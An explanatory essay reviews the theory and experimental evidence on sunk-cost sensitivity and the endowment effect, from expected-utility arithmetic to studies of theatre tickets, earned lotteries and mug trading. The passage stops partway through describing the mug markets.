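# Sunk costs, the endowment effect and the instinctual valuation hypothesis

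## What does expected-utility theory say about spent costs and owned goods?

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and cannot recover. People often let such costs influence their later choices. They also tend to value a good more because they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. For example, the owner of a mug typically asks more for it than she would have paid to get it. Redish, Chastain and colleagues (2024), in *Policy consequences of the new neuroeconomic framework*, connect both patterns with instinct. They describe the brain as having several decision systems, including an instinctual (or Pavlovian) one that learns when to release actions from a limited, largely inborn repertoire, such as fighting or fleeing. Modellers often treat this system as "providing additional utility to simple outcomes", and researchers have proposed that the extra utility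 underlies both effects. If so, people give a half-finished project or a mug they own extra value that a calculation of its future benefits would leave out.

*From Cashews to Nudges* (Thaler, 2018), the written version of Thaler's Nobel lecture in economics, illustrates each effect with a story. Thaler and a friend had free tickets to a basketball game, normally a 75-minute drive away, but stayed home because of a snowstorm. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid for the tickets. In the second story, the chair of Thaler's department had bought wine for as little as $5 a bottle, and a local shop would now pay him $100 for some of those bottles. He drank them instead of selling, yet he had a rule against paying more than $30 for any bottle. He apparently valued the same bottle at more than $100 when deciding whether to sell and at less than $100 when deciding whether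 to buy.

### Expected utility

Expected-utility theory is an account of how to choose when you do not know what your choice will lead to. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act *A* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(*A*) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

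Here p₁ is the probability that the act leads to the first outcome, u₁ is the utility of that outcome, and so on. According to the theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility is therefore 5 for taking it and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so she should take it.

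The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker rates carrying the umbrella at 4, getting wet at 2 and walking free and dry at 8. Her ranking of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for carrying it. The zero point makes no difference, because adding the same amount to every utility, or subtracting it, keeps the acts in the same order, and most of the argument about sunk costs depends on this.

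### Why a spent cost cancels

A firm has spent 90 on a project that needs 10 more to finish and will then return 8. If the firm finishes, it ends up at −90 − 10 + 8 = −92. If it stops, it ends up at −90. Stopping is better by 2, however much the firm has already spent. As Redish and colleagues put it, all the possible futures include the same sunk costs, so the best choice should not depend on them.

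The rule can also favour finishing. If the project were going to return 12, finishing would be better than quitting by 2, even though the venture as a whole would lose 88 and the firm should never have started it.

Arkes and Blumer, whose 1985 paper *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* began much of the experimental work, quote a nuclear-industry strategy of putting a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground before protesters notice, on the theory that nobody in their right mind would then stop the plant. The strategy relies on people letting money already spent affect their decision. Arkes and Blumer grant that many people reason this way, but they call the reasoning irrational.

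To tell whether someone is counting a sunk cost, one has to compare her with a version of herself who never paid it but now faces the same options at the same prices. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody proposes that you honour sunk costs if you go to the opera on a ticket that cost you $100 but, holding all else fixed, would have stayed home had you found the ticket in the street. The clause "holding all else fixed" rules out cases like that of someone who would use her $100 ticket but, without it, would have to pay $1,000 at the door and would stay home. She is not honouring a sunk cost, since losing the ticket changes what going would cost her from now on. Doody admits that the clause is less clear in other cases. If wasting a ticket you bought will make you feel guilty, it is debatable whether the guilt should be held fixed, and the answer matters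 a good deal to whether the sunk cost effect contradicts expected-utility theory at all.

### When past spending matters without any mistake

In the project example, the 10 still to pay and the 8 to come back were certain. Such amounts are rarely certain in real projects, and when they are uncertain, the amount already spent can be evidence about them. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that, for this and other reasons, it is often rational to respond to sunk costs. The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a 2007 text in which McAfee and his co-authors explain that this depends on the hazard, the chance that the next unit of spending will complete the project. Someone digging a tunnel of roughly known length gets closer to the end with every metre, so the hazard rises and past digging is a reason to go on. Someone looking for lost keys tries the most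 likely places first, so the hazard falls and an hour of failure is a reason to give up. Past investment provides no information about the future only if the hazard is exactly constant.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) starts from the premise that agents who can process unlimited information should ignore sunk costs, then considers agents with limits. For example, a manager who has forgotten why she approved a project can still see how much she paid to start it, and can infer from that amount that the project once looked valuable.

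Reputation can also make finishing a project the better choice, because people who drop one may look unreliable or reveal that they chose badly. Doody defends honouring sunk costs on this basis, arguing that social creatures depend on others wanting them as teammates and so have reason to care whether a flattering story about their past choices remains plausible. In the numerical example, the 90 still cancels, but a future reputational loss of 3 from stopping would make finishing the better choice by 1.

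Finally, spending leaves a person poorer, and poorer people have reason to treat risk differently. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that had an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man could sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper could not. Suppose a woman starts with 100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She can put 10 into a venture that is equally likely to return 22 or nothing.

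- If she has spent nothing so far, declining gives √100 = 10 and investing gives ½√112 + ½√90 ≈ 10.03. She should invest.
- If she has already spent 90, declining gives √10 ≈ 3.16 and investing gives ½√22 + ½√0 ≈ 2.35. She should decline.

Her past spending does affect what she should choose, but here it makes her more cautious, the opposite of throwing good money after bad. The effect nearly vanishes for small sums. Thaler notes that traditional expected-utility theory defines utility over lifetime wealth, and the price of a basketball ticket barely changes that. Time is a tighter constraint than money for most people. McAfee and his co-authors point out that someone with few years left has less time to recoup an investment in something new, so she may reasonably be slower to abandon what she has.

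In all of these cases the past matters because something about the future differs. Sunk-cost sensitivity, strictly defined, means that the size of the sunk cost changes people's choices when the future consequences are the same. An experiment that only shows that people carry on after paying does not establish this.

### Buying prices and selling prices

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give to get a good. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to give it up. Horowitz's *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes a typical experiment, in which one person gets a coffee mug and names the sum she would take to return it, while another person without a mug names the sum she would pay for one.

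A gap between the two prices need not be a bias, and a worked case shows why. Suppose a woman has $100,000, her utility from money is the square root of her wealth in thousands of dollars, and owning a certain good adds a fixed amount *g* to her utility. Her two prices solve these equations, in thousands of dollars:

√(100 − WTP) + *g* = √100

√(100 + WTA) = √100 + *g*

If *g* is 1, she would pay $19,000 for the good and would sell it for $21,000. If *g* is 8, she would pay $96,000 and would want $224,000 to sell it. The equations assign no extra value to the good because she owns it. The gap arises because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can ask, and because she is better off to begin with when she owns the good. Economists call this an income effect. For a mug worth about $6 to her, the same equations give a gap of less than a tenth of a cent.

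If a shop sells identical copies of the expensive good for $30,000, she will not pay anyone more than that, because she can go to the shop. She will also sell hers for $30,000, because she can replace it. The $128,000 gap between her buying and selling prices disappears, though her tastes have not changed. The economist Michael Hanemann generalized this effect of substitutes in 1991. *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) explains his result that the gap depends on how strongly demand for the good rises with income, divided by how easily other things can substitute for it. With a perfect substitute the gap is zero, and with none it can be infinite. Standard theory therefore implies near-equal buying and selling prices for a mug or a chocolate bar, but not necessarily for a person's health.

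Shogren and colleagues tested this with 142 students at Iowa State University. In repeated auctions, some students bid to upgrade a small piece of candy to a brand-name bar, while others named the payment they would accept for the reverse swap. The average selling price was 11 cents above the buying price in the first round, but within 3 cents of it by the third. In other auctions, the swap was between an ordinary lunch, with its usual small risk of food poisoning, and a carefully screened one, and the gap mostly persisted. For one bacterium, *Campylobacter*, buyers offered an average of $0.86 in the last rounds and sellers wanted $3.03, even after both groups had read what the risk was.

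The contrast partly supports Hanemann. The shops also sold candy bars during the first round, so a lack of substitutes cannot explain the 11 cents. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) also found that having a substitute narrowed the gap, but the gap was significant with or without one.

Standard theory would be contradicted if people's preferences depended on which good they started with. Economists describe preferences with indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of goods that a person likes equally well. Income effects move her from one curve to another, but the curves themselves should be the same whichever good she starts with. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, call this assumption reversibility. If someone who owns *x* is indifferent about swapping it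 for *y*, she should also be indifferent about swapping *y* for *x* when she owns *y*. They also describe a way to test the assumption without any income effect. One group receives mugs and says at which prices they would sell them. A group of "choosers" says, for each price on the same list, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Everyone is choosing between leaving with a mug and leaving with the money, so the two groups should name the same price on average. If they do not, neither wealth nor the availability of mugs in shops can explain the difference.

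### Choice, advice and mechanism

Three claims are easily confused but need different evidence: that people finish bad projects, that they ought not to, and that an instinctual circuit makes them do it. Observed choices settle the descriptive question of how people choose, but they can't alone settle the normative question of how people ought to choose. Thaler thinks the basic flaw of neoclassical economics is that it uses one theory, optimisation, both to describe choices and to prescribe them. He teaches his business students to maximise expected utility but does not expect people in general to do it.

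Claims about the process that produces a choice are separate, because expected-utility theory can predict someone's choices correctly even if nothing in her head resembles a weighted average. Redish and colleagues would separate process from advice less cleanly, since they hold that every standard of optimal choice rests on assumptions about process. They credit the economist Herbert Simon with the point that a fairly good action taken quickly can beat a slow search for the best one, and add their own example of a zebra choosing which way to run from a lion. The point is sound, but it is a weaker defense of sunk-cost sensitivity than one might hope, because leaving the 90 out of the sum takes less effort than including it. A shortage of time for arithmetic therefore could not excuse counting the 90, though a limit on memory could.

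The instinctual valuation hypothesis is a claim about process, but its wording can be confusing because many decision theorists use "utility" simply as a measure of preference. In that sense, "instinct adds utility to a mug" means only that the owner prefers to keep it, which everyone already knew. The hypothesis tells us more if the added value comes from an identifiable system that works in its own regular way, adding value in some situations and not in others.

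Those habits could produce a pattern of behaviour that rival explanations do not predict. Information, reputation and several other things can also produce persistence after spending, so persistence alone does not distinguish instinct from them. Research on parental care shows how hard it can be to find a pattern that does. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1972 that mothers desert their young less readily than fathers because they have invested more in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that the decision depends instead on how much investment the young still need, and that older offspring are the better prospect because they need less. A parent guided by past investment will usually protect the same offspring as one guided by future investment.

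*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts a 1991 experiment in which Maestripieri and Alleva separated the effect of past investment from that of current litter size. They let some mother mice rear eight pups for eight days, took four pups away a few hours before the test, and then introduced a male intruder. If past investment drove the defence, these mothers should have fought harder than mothers who had only ever had four pups. They did not, but mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than both groups.

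Redish and colleagues offer a prediction about the endowment effect that might serve a similar purpose. They describe the instinctual system as having no separate capacity for imagination, so the effect should depend on immediate, concrete experience of the good. A mug on the desk should produce a larger effect than a mug the owner has only read about. The main rival explanation is loss aversion, the idea that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, and in its simplest form it requires only ownership. But people also learn what a mug is like by handling it, and may feel more strongly that it is theirs, so a defender of loss aversion could predict the same result. The prediction favors the instinctual account over loss aversion only if an experimenter has ruled out both of these explanations.

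## Do people let money, time and effort already spent change their choices?

A clean test of sunk-cost sensitivity varies only what people have already spent. The experimenter has to set that amount at random, because people who choose to pay more for something usually want it more. It also helps if the choice has real consequences. Few studies meet all these conditions, and the size of the effect differs among those that come closest.

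### Hypothetical choices

In the 1980 version of Thaler's basketball story, a man goes out in a snowstorm to see a game because he has paid $40 for his ticket. The story is persuasive because most readers recognise the behaviour, but small changes make the behaviour look absurd. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) describes a man who has instead paid $100 for a financial option. Exercising it yields $180 in good weather but loses another $20 in a snowstorm. Hardly anyone would expect him to exercise it in the snow just because he had paid for it. Even if the intuition about the ticket is right, it may not extend to every kind of spending.

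Arkes and Blumer put similar cases to students in Ohio and Oregon. In one, you have bought a $100 ticket for a ski weekend in Michigan and a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin, and you expect to enjoy Wisconsin more. Then you notice that the trips fall on the same weekend, and you cannot return or sell either ticket. Someone who ignored sunk costs should choose Wisconsin, but 33 of 61 students chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer did not ask a second group about two trips that had cost the same, so we can't tell how many students picked Michigan for other reasons, such as misreading the question or assuming that the more expensive trip must be better.

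Their aircraft question did have a comparison group. One group of students imagined running an airline that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival then started selling a similar plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the airline should spend the last 10% of the money. In the other group's story, the airline had not started, and an employee suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on building a plane invisible to radar. Only 10 of 60 students said it should.

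Respondents may have rejected the second project because a plane costing $1 million in total sounds worse than one costing $10 million. Arkes and Blumer therefore gave new respondents the second story with $10 million in place of $1 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. This fixed the mismatch in total cost but introduced another, since these respondents had $10 million still to spend and the original group had only $1 million. Neither comparison keeps everything about the future the same. Still, the gap is almost 70 percentage points, and these mismatches are unlikely to explain all of it, because every version mentions a better plane already on sale.

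Past spending might also influence choices by making people more optimistic. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100, those who had already invested averaged 41 and the others 34. Someone who overestimates the chance of success could still be maximising expected utility based on that estimate. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel tested this explanation by telling half of their participants the exact probability of success. Those participants still favoured the project more if they had already spent money on it, so optimism is not necessary for the effect. Arkes and Blumer also found the effect just as strong among students who had taken economics courses, so training does not seem to remove it.

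### Theatre tickets at random prices

Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment. The first 60 people to ask for season tickets to the Ohio University Theater in 1982 paid $15, $13 or $8, according to a random order set beforehand. The ticket seller told those who paid less that the discount was a promotion. The researchers collected colour-coded ticket stubs at each performance. They excluded six people who had bought as couples, leaving groups of 18, 19 and 17.

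Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The money discounted buyers saved is unlikely to explain the early difference, because $2 spread over the season came to about six cents a week.

The statistical support is thin, though. Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and neither comparison would have reached the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test. Their overall analysis of variance found no significant effect of price. Oddly, a $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did. If the size of the sunk cost matters, people who paid $8 should have gone less often than people who paid $13. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*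 (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) adds that a higher price could suggest better plays. That objection seems weaker, because the buyers had already asked for their tickets and knew that any discount was a promotion.

### A lottery earned and a lottery given

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell designed a much larger test in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020). Their definition of the sunk cost effect excludes spending that itself changes what an option is worth, as when hours of violin practice make playing more enjoyable.

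The researchers recruited 528 Americans online and assigned them to three groups. People in the main group counted letters in five blocks of Latin text, with 60 seconds for each block. Those who scored at least 6 points out of 10 earned a lottery with a 10% chance of paying $10. The researchers then unexpectedly offered to swap it for one with a 20% chance of paying $10. The second lottery dominates the first, meaning it is better whatever the person's attitude to risk. The swap was worth an extra $1 on average, a quarter of the $4 fee for taking part.

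A second group received the 10% lottery without doing any counting and then got the same offer. A third group owned neither lottery and chose between them.

| How people came to have the 10% lottery | People | Chose it over the 20% lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Earned it by counting letters | 268 | 62 (23%) |
| Received it for nothing | 197 | 14 (7%) |
| Did not have it | 25 | 0 |

People who earn something also own it, so without the second group, the endowment effect could have explained all 62 refusals in the first. People in the second group owned the same lottery but had spent nothing to get it, so their 7% estimates the effect of ownership alone. Earning the lottery adds the remaining 16 percentage points, and Ronayne and colleagues conclude that the endowment effect accounts for only about a third of the total.

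This is the strongest evidence that effort already spent can change a real choice. The main group lost 38 of its 306 members because they failed to earn the lottery. Even if all 38 would have switched, 20% of the group would have kept the worse lottery. Pride in doing well does not explain the result, since people with higher scores were less likely to keep what they had earned. The researchers also adjusted the difficulty of the text to each person's performance, so that good and bad counters would feel they had made a similar effort.

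The division into thirds is uncertain for two reasons. First, the subtraction assumes that people feel ownership equally strongly whether they earned the lottery or received it. If earning something makes it feel more like one's own, some of the 16 points are due to the endowment effect. Second, the straight-choice group had only 25 people. Even if 11% of people picked the worse lottery by mistake, a group that size would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. The 7% in the second group could therefore all be due to mistakes, with no endowment effect. Neither problem undermines the finding that earning the lottery made people more likely to keep it.

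The result also goes further than Thaler's ticket example, where the man in the snowstorm can tell himself that he loves basketball. Eyster and colleagues predict a sunk-cost effect only when people can justify their choice by their tastes in some such way. Taste can't justify preferring a 10% chance of $10 to a 20% chance, yet almost a quarter of the people who had earned the 10% chance kept it.

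Ronayne and colleagues also looked at who kept the worse lottery. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, were about 11 percentage points less likely to keep it. Verbal reasoning, which the researchers used as a measure of accumulated knowledge, had an even stronger association, but skill at abstract visual puzzles had no separate association. These results fit the idea that people feel an immediate pull towards what they have worked for and need to notice that pull before they can resist it. But the pull need not be an instinct, because a rule learned in childhood can also feel immediate. People who do well on such tests may also read offers more carefully.

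### Null results in the laboratory and the field

Other experimenters have looked for the effect with real stakes and found little. Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007), in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island and could pay to move to another, at a cost that turned out to be either high or low. If sunk costs mattered, players should have stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach. The researchers tried eleven variations, including different displays and different ways of learning how much treasure an island held, and found a "surprisingly small" effect that barely changed across them. Ronayne and colleagues suggest that the effect was weak because the players' actions did not determine the size of the cost.

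*Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (Wibral, Riedl and Negrini, 2020) describes a laboratory test in which participants made an initial investment in a project and then decided whether to put in more. The experimenters controlled both the size of the first investment and the investor's responsibility for it. A later version of the work, *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral), reports no standard sunk-cost bias. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the results suggest the reverse, that people who had paid more at the start were less committed to going on.

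Field experiments have a practical motive, because if paying for a product makes people use it, charging for health products in poor countries might do some good. But buyers at a high price may use a product more because the price has put off people who did not really want it. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, separated the two effects while selling a water-purifying solution door to door in Zambia. They offered households the solution at a randomly chosen price, then gave those who agreed to buy it a further random discount, so households that had accepted the same offer could pay different amounts.

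They found that use among buyers rose with the offer price, by 4% for each 10% increase according to J-PAL, a research network that summarises such trials. But what people actually paid had no consistent effect on use. Cohen and Dupas found a similar null result with mosquito nets in the same year.

*Tuition fees and sunk-cost effects* (Ketel, Linde and colleagues, 2016) tested for a sunk-cost effect in education by giving random discounts to students who had signed up for extra tutorials. Each student drew the discount in a closed envelope, so the price could not signal the quality of the teaching. Across all 327 students, those who had paid more neither attended more often nor performed better. An earlier version, *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (2014), reported a significant effect among the 45% of students whose answers to hypothetical questions had identified them as prone to honour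 sunk costs. The published version describes this subgroup's results only as consistent with such an effect.

The positive result comes from Ecuador, where Oosterbeek reports in *Does paying for education affect attendance?* that giving pupils free school uniforms lowered attendance by an average of 2.3 percentage points, in schools where average attendance was about 92%. Enrolment did not change, so free uniforms had apparently not drawn in less committed families. The effect was 2.7 points in July, close to zero in September and 3.7 points in November, so it did not fade steadily as the effect in the theatre did.

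Ho and colleagues also reported a sunk cost effect in 2018, among car owners in Singapore, where government policy makes cars very expensive and changes the sunk cost of buying one. People who had sunk more money into their cars drove more. The sums were far larger than any experimenter could charge, but the researchers could not assign them at random, and someone who buys a car when cars are especially expensive may simply need to drive more. A statistical model can adjust for some of these differences, but less reliably than assigning discounts at random.

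### How large is the effect of money?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspected that the field experiments had missed the sunk cost effect because they all used discounts. People may see paying less than the normal price as a gain, and if they honour sunk costs to avoid a loss, a gain should not affect their choices. A charge above the normal price should be more likely to produce the effect.

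To test this, they recruited 1,806 Americans online and sold them tickets to a game in which players earned money by counting zeros. Buyers knew that the ticket was equally likely to cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned the actual price only after buying it. Players could stop whenever they liked, and their earnings per round fell over time. Because the price was random, it gave them no information about the game, and it didn't affect what they could earn by playing another minute.

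People who had paid $2.50 played 1.1 minutes longer than those who had paid $0.50, in a game that lasted 13.7 minutes on average. This difference of 0.09 standard deviations narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, even in a one-sided test (p = 0.053), but became significant after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. The results did not confirm the researchers' suspicion about discounts. Raising the price from $0.50 to $1.50 added 0.6 minutes, and raising it from $1.50 to $2.50 added another 0.5, so charges that should have felt like losses had no larger effect than the others.

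A simpler explanation of the null results is that the effect of money is small and most studies are too small to find it. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. Ketel and colleagues had 327 people in total. Their null result is evidence against a large effect of tuition fees on attendance, but it provides almost no evidence for or against an effect of 0.09 standard deviations.

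### Do the scenarios measure one thing?

*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the effect as well documented in surveys, which use stories, but calls the behavioural evidence from real choices "limited and inconsistent". One possible reason is that the stories do not all measure the same tendency.

Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, checked whether people who honour sunk costs in one story also do so in others. They gave 198 people seven stories in the tradition of Arkes and Blumer and calculated omega, which estimates how much of the variation in total scores comes from something the questions share. Researchers usually want an omega of at least 0.7 or 0.8, but here it was 0.57. In a second experiment, with 197 other people and twelve more varied stories, omega for the full set was below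 0.2 in each version of the experiment. For the six stories that other researchers had already published, it was at most 0.34. Cognitive reflection, which had predicted behaviour so well in Ronayne and colleagues' experiment, had no consistent relation to the answers.

The first experiment has a flaw that may have lowered its score. The example vignette that Białek and Biesiada print is Arkes and Blumer's comparison story, in which an employee suggests a new plane and the company has spent nothing on it. People who agree to build that plane are not honouring a sunk cost, so there is no reason to expect their answers to match those about the ski trip. The second experiment is harder to dismiss, and a much older study supports its result. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Baron and colleagues found in 1993 that children's answers to two sunk-cost questions had a correlation of only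 0.17.

Ronayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave all 528 participants 18 scenarios about money, time, effort and emotional attachment, to be answered on a six-point scale. A single factor described the answers best, and the eight scenarios most closely tied to it became the SCE-8 scale. But picking the best eight of 18 favours consistency, and six-point answers record more detail than yes-or-no answers. The SCE-8's correlation with actually keeping the worse lottery was only 0.26, which is enough to be useful in a large sample but leaves most of the variation in who kept the lottery unexplained.

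The average effect can be real even if individuals respond inconsistently across stories. Past spending could sway many people in the aircraft story and many others in the ski story. But the low correlations undermine the assumption that sunk-cost sensitivity is a single trait that a researcher can measure with any convenient story and trace to a single cause. If one instinctual system produced all these answers, they should correlate more strongly, unless the stories differ greatly in how strongly they engage that system.

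### Mental effort

In 2009 Cunha and Caldieraro reported that people who had put more mental effort into choosing a product were more likely to stay with it when a slightly better one came along. Otto tried to replicate the finding several times in 2010 and failed. *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), by Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, including Otto, reports a more positive result.

Bogdanov and colleagues think the earlier experiments used the wrong kind of decision. A 2015 meta-analysis of sunk-cost studies by Roth, Robbert and Straus distinguished utilisation decisions from progress decisions. In a utilisation decision, such as the one about the ski tickets, a person chooses between things she already has and gets something either way. In a progress decision, such as the one about the aircraft, she must spend more or lose everything she has put in. Bogdanov and colleagues expected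 past effort to matter more in progress decisions. They also cite the meta-analysis to support the idea that people who have spent more money feel a larger sunk cost. Pooling studies gives a better average, but it doesn't correct flaws that many of them share, such as a reliance on hypothetical choices.

In their task, people chose whether to solve arithmetic problems as an investment in "projects". A screen showed how hard the next problem was and the project's chance of success. That chance was 40%, 50% or 60%, and did not depend on getting the answer right. Some projects ended after one problem. In others, participants learned after the first problem that they would have to solve a second or abandon the project. The researchers ran the experiment with 36 people in a laboratory and then with 89 online.

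Participants were much more willing to solve a problem for a project they had already worked on. The odds that they would invest were about 4.5 times as high in the laboratory, where 84% of participants showed the pattern, and about 8 times as high online, where 92% did. People were also more likely to continue to a hard second problem if the first had been hard, but the difficulty of the first made no difference when the second was easy.

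These effects are large, but the comparisons do not isolate past effort. Someone deciding about the first problem knew that the project might require a second, as it did in two-thirds of the trials. By the second problem, people knew that no more would follow, so they had less work ahead for the same possible reward. That would make them more willing to continue even if they ignored the effort already spent.

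The comparison between hard and easy first problems avoids this difficulty but has another. People reached the second stage only if they had accepted the first problem, so those who had just solved a hard problem had already been willing to take one on and would be readier to accept another. This is attrition bias, a distortion that arises because the cases that remain differ from those that dropped out. Bogdanov and colleagues' statistical model accounts for some people being keener to invest in general, but not for some people minding hard problems less than others do, and that difference could produce their result. The researchers also mention that people may have felt more confident after solving a hard problem, and that effort is difficult to separate from the time it takes.

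An experimenter could remove the bias by assigning the first problem and letting people decide only about the second. Until someone does this, the earned lottery is better evidence about effort, even though it involved a utilisation decision, for which Bogdanov and colleagues expected a weaker effect.

### Money, time and effort compared

For a while, time seemed to be an exception. In 2001 Soman reported that people who readily let money already spent change their choices mostly ignored time already spent, and suggested that they find it harder to keep accounts of time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (*Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, 2023) repeated three of his studies with 821 Americans, after registering their plans in advance.

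In the first study, participants imagined having spent more money or time on a theatre ticket than on a ticket for a rock concert they would rather attend. 48% chose the theatre when they had spent money, compared with 13% when they had spent time. Soman had found a wider gap, of 62% against 5%.

The second study is more informative because some participants had no sunk cost. Participants chose between finishing a rocket engine and a solar-powered pump for a competition, with the same work remaining on each. The engine was less promising because the previous year's winner had entered one. The figures show how many people chose the engine.

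| | Engine already begun | Nothing spent yet |
|---|---|---|
| Money, Soman | 55% | 24% |
| Time, Soman | 20% | 19% |
| Money, Petrov and colleagues | 31% | 11% |
| Time, Petrov and colleagues | 35% | 7% |

Soman found that money already spent affected people's choices, but found no such effect for time. Petrov and colleagues found effects of both, which did not differ significantly. In their third study, some participants read a passage about the economic value of time. Soman's account implies that this should strengthen the effect of time already spent, but it made no difference. People seem to count lost time in some scenarios and not in others, and nobody has a good explanation of which.

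Evidence from real choices about time is harder to find. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to randomly make 410 YouTube users wait zero, five or ten seconds before they could skip an advertisement, across 11,328 viewings. If time already spent waiting made people keep watching, those who waited longer should have spent longer with the video. Overall they did not, but the share who left before the video began was 5.2 percentage points higher with a ten-second wait than with none. These departures could hide a small sunk-cost effect among those who stayed.

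The evidence therefore differs for money, effort and time. For money, people clearly honour sunk costs in hypothetical choices, including some where future costs and benefits are the same, but the best-controlled experiment with real payments found an effect close to the limit of what it could detect. The effect may be larger for larger sums, as it appeared to be among the Singapore drivers. For effort, the earned lottery experiment found a moderate effect on a real choice, but participants also spent time, and no one has yet repeated the result with different amounts of work. For time alone, the evidence from hypothetical choices is good in one scenario and weak in another, and the advertisement experiment is largely inconclusive. Most of the behavioural evidence that sunk time affects choices comes from tasks in which people, mice and rats wait for rewards and can give up partway through.

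## Do people value a good more because they own it?

In the earned-lottery experiment, the 7% who kept a worse lottery they had received for free may have been attached to it or mistaken. Researchers who study ownership directly usually either offer people the chance to swap one good for another, or ask owners for a selling price and non-owners for a buying price.

### Swapping mugs for chocolate

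*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports an exchange experiment with three classes at the University of Victoria. Knetsch gave each of the 76 students in the first class a coffee mug, which they kept with them while they filled in a short questionnaire. The experimenter then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Anyone who preferred the chocolate only had to hold up a paper marked "trade", and a helper made the swap immediately. In the second class, 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. The 55 students in the third class started with neither and chose one.

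| Students started with | Number | Preferred the mug | Preferred the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If ownership made no difference, 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners should have traded, in line with the choices of the third class. That would have been about 82 trades among 163 people, but there were about 17.

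The prediction that roughly half of people will trade does not depend on how popular mugs are, because handing out two goods at random in equal numbers gives about half of people the one they like less. If everyone preferred mugs to chocolate, all the chocolate owners would trade and none of the mug owners would.

Wealth cannot explain the result, because everyone was choosing between the same two things. The effort of trading can't explain much of it either. But offering people a swap reveals little about how strongly they prefer to keep what they have. A student who barely cares which good she takes home needs only a slight reason to keep the one she was given. She might feel awkward about waving a piece of paper in front of her classmates, or think it rude to hand back a present.

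Knetsch's second experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. He gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars each and asked for the smallest sum they would accept for both. He gave another 39 students $2 each and asked for the smallest number of bars they would accept in exchange. The students who started with chocolate valued a bar at $1.83 on average, and those who started with money valued it at $0.90. Attachment to the chocolate may not explain the whole difference, since the second group may have been just as attached to their $2.

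### Markets for mugs

Some economists suspected that such results came from inexperience and would disappear in a market where people could learn. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested this by setting up markets in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. The Coase theorem implies that if trading costs nothing and income effects are small, who owns a good at first does not affect who ends up with it.

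The experimenters began with 44 students at Cornell University, using tokens instead of mugs. They told each student what a token was worth to her, from $0.25 to $8.75, and promised to redeem it for that amount. Half the students owned a token and half could buy one. Each student marked whether she would trade at each price on a list. The experimenters then calculated the market-clearing price, at which the number of willing sellers matches the number of willing buyers. Over three rounds, theory predicted 33 trades, and the students made exactly 33.

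Next the experimenters gave every second student a mug that cost $6 at the university bookstore. They ran four more markets with the same kind of form and announced that one of the four, picked at random, would count. In their 1991 summary, Kahneman and colleagues explain why half the mugs should have changed hands. They call the 22 students who like mugs most "mug lovers" and the other 22 "mug haters". Since a student's seat has nothing to do with her taste in mugs, about 11 mugs go to lovers, who keep them. The other 11 go to haters, who should sell them to the 11 lovers without one.

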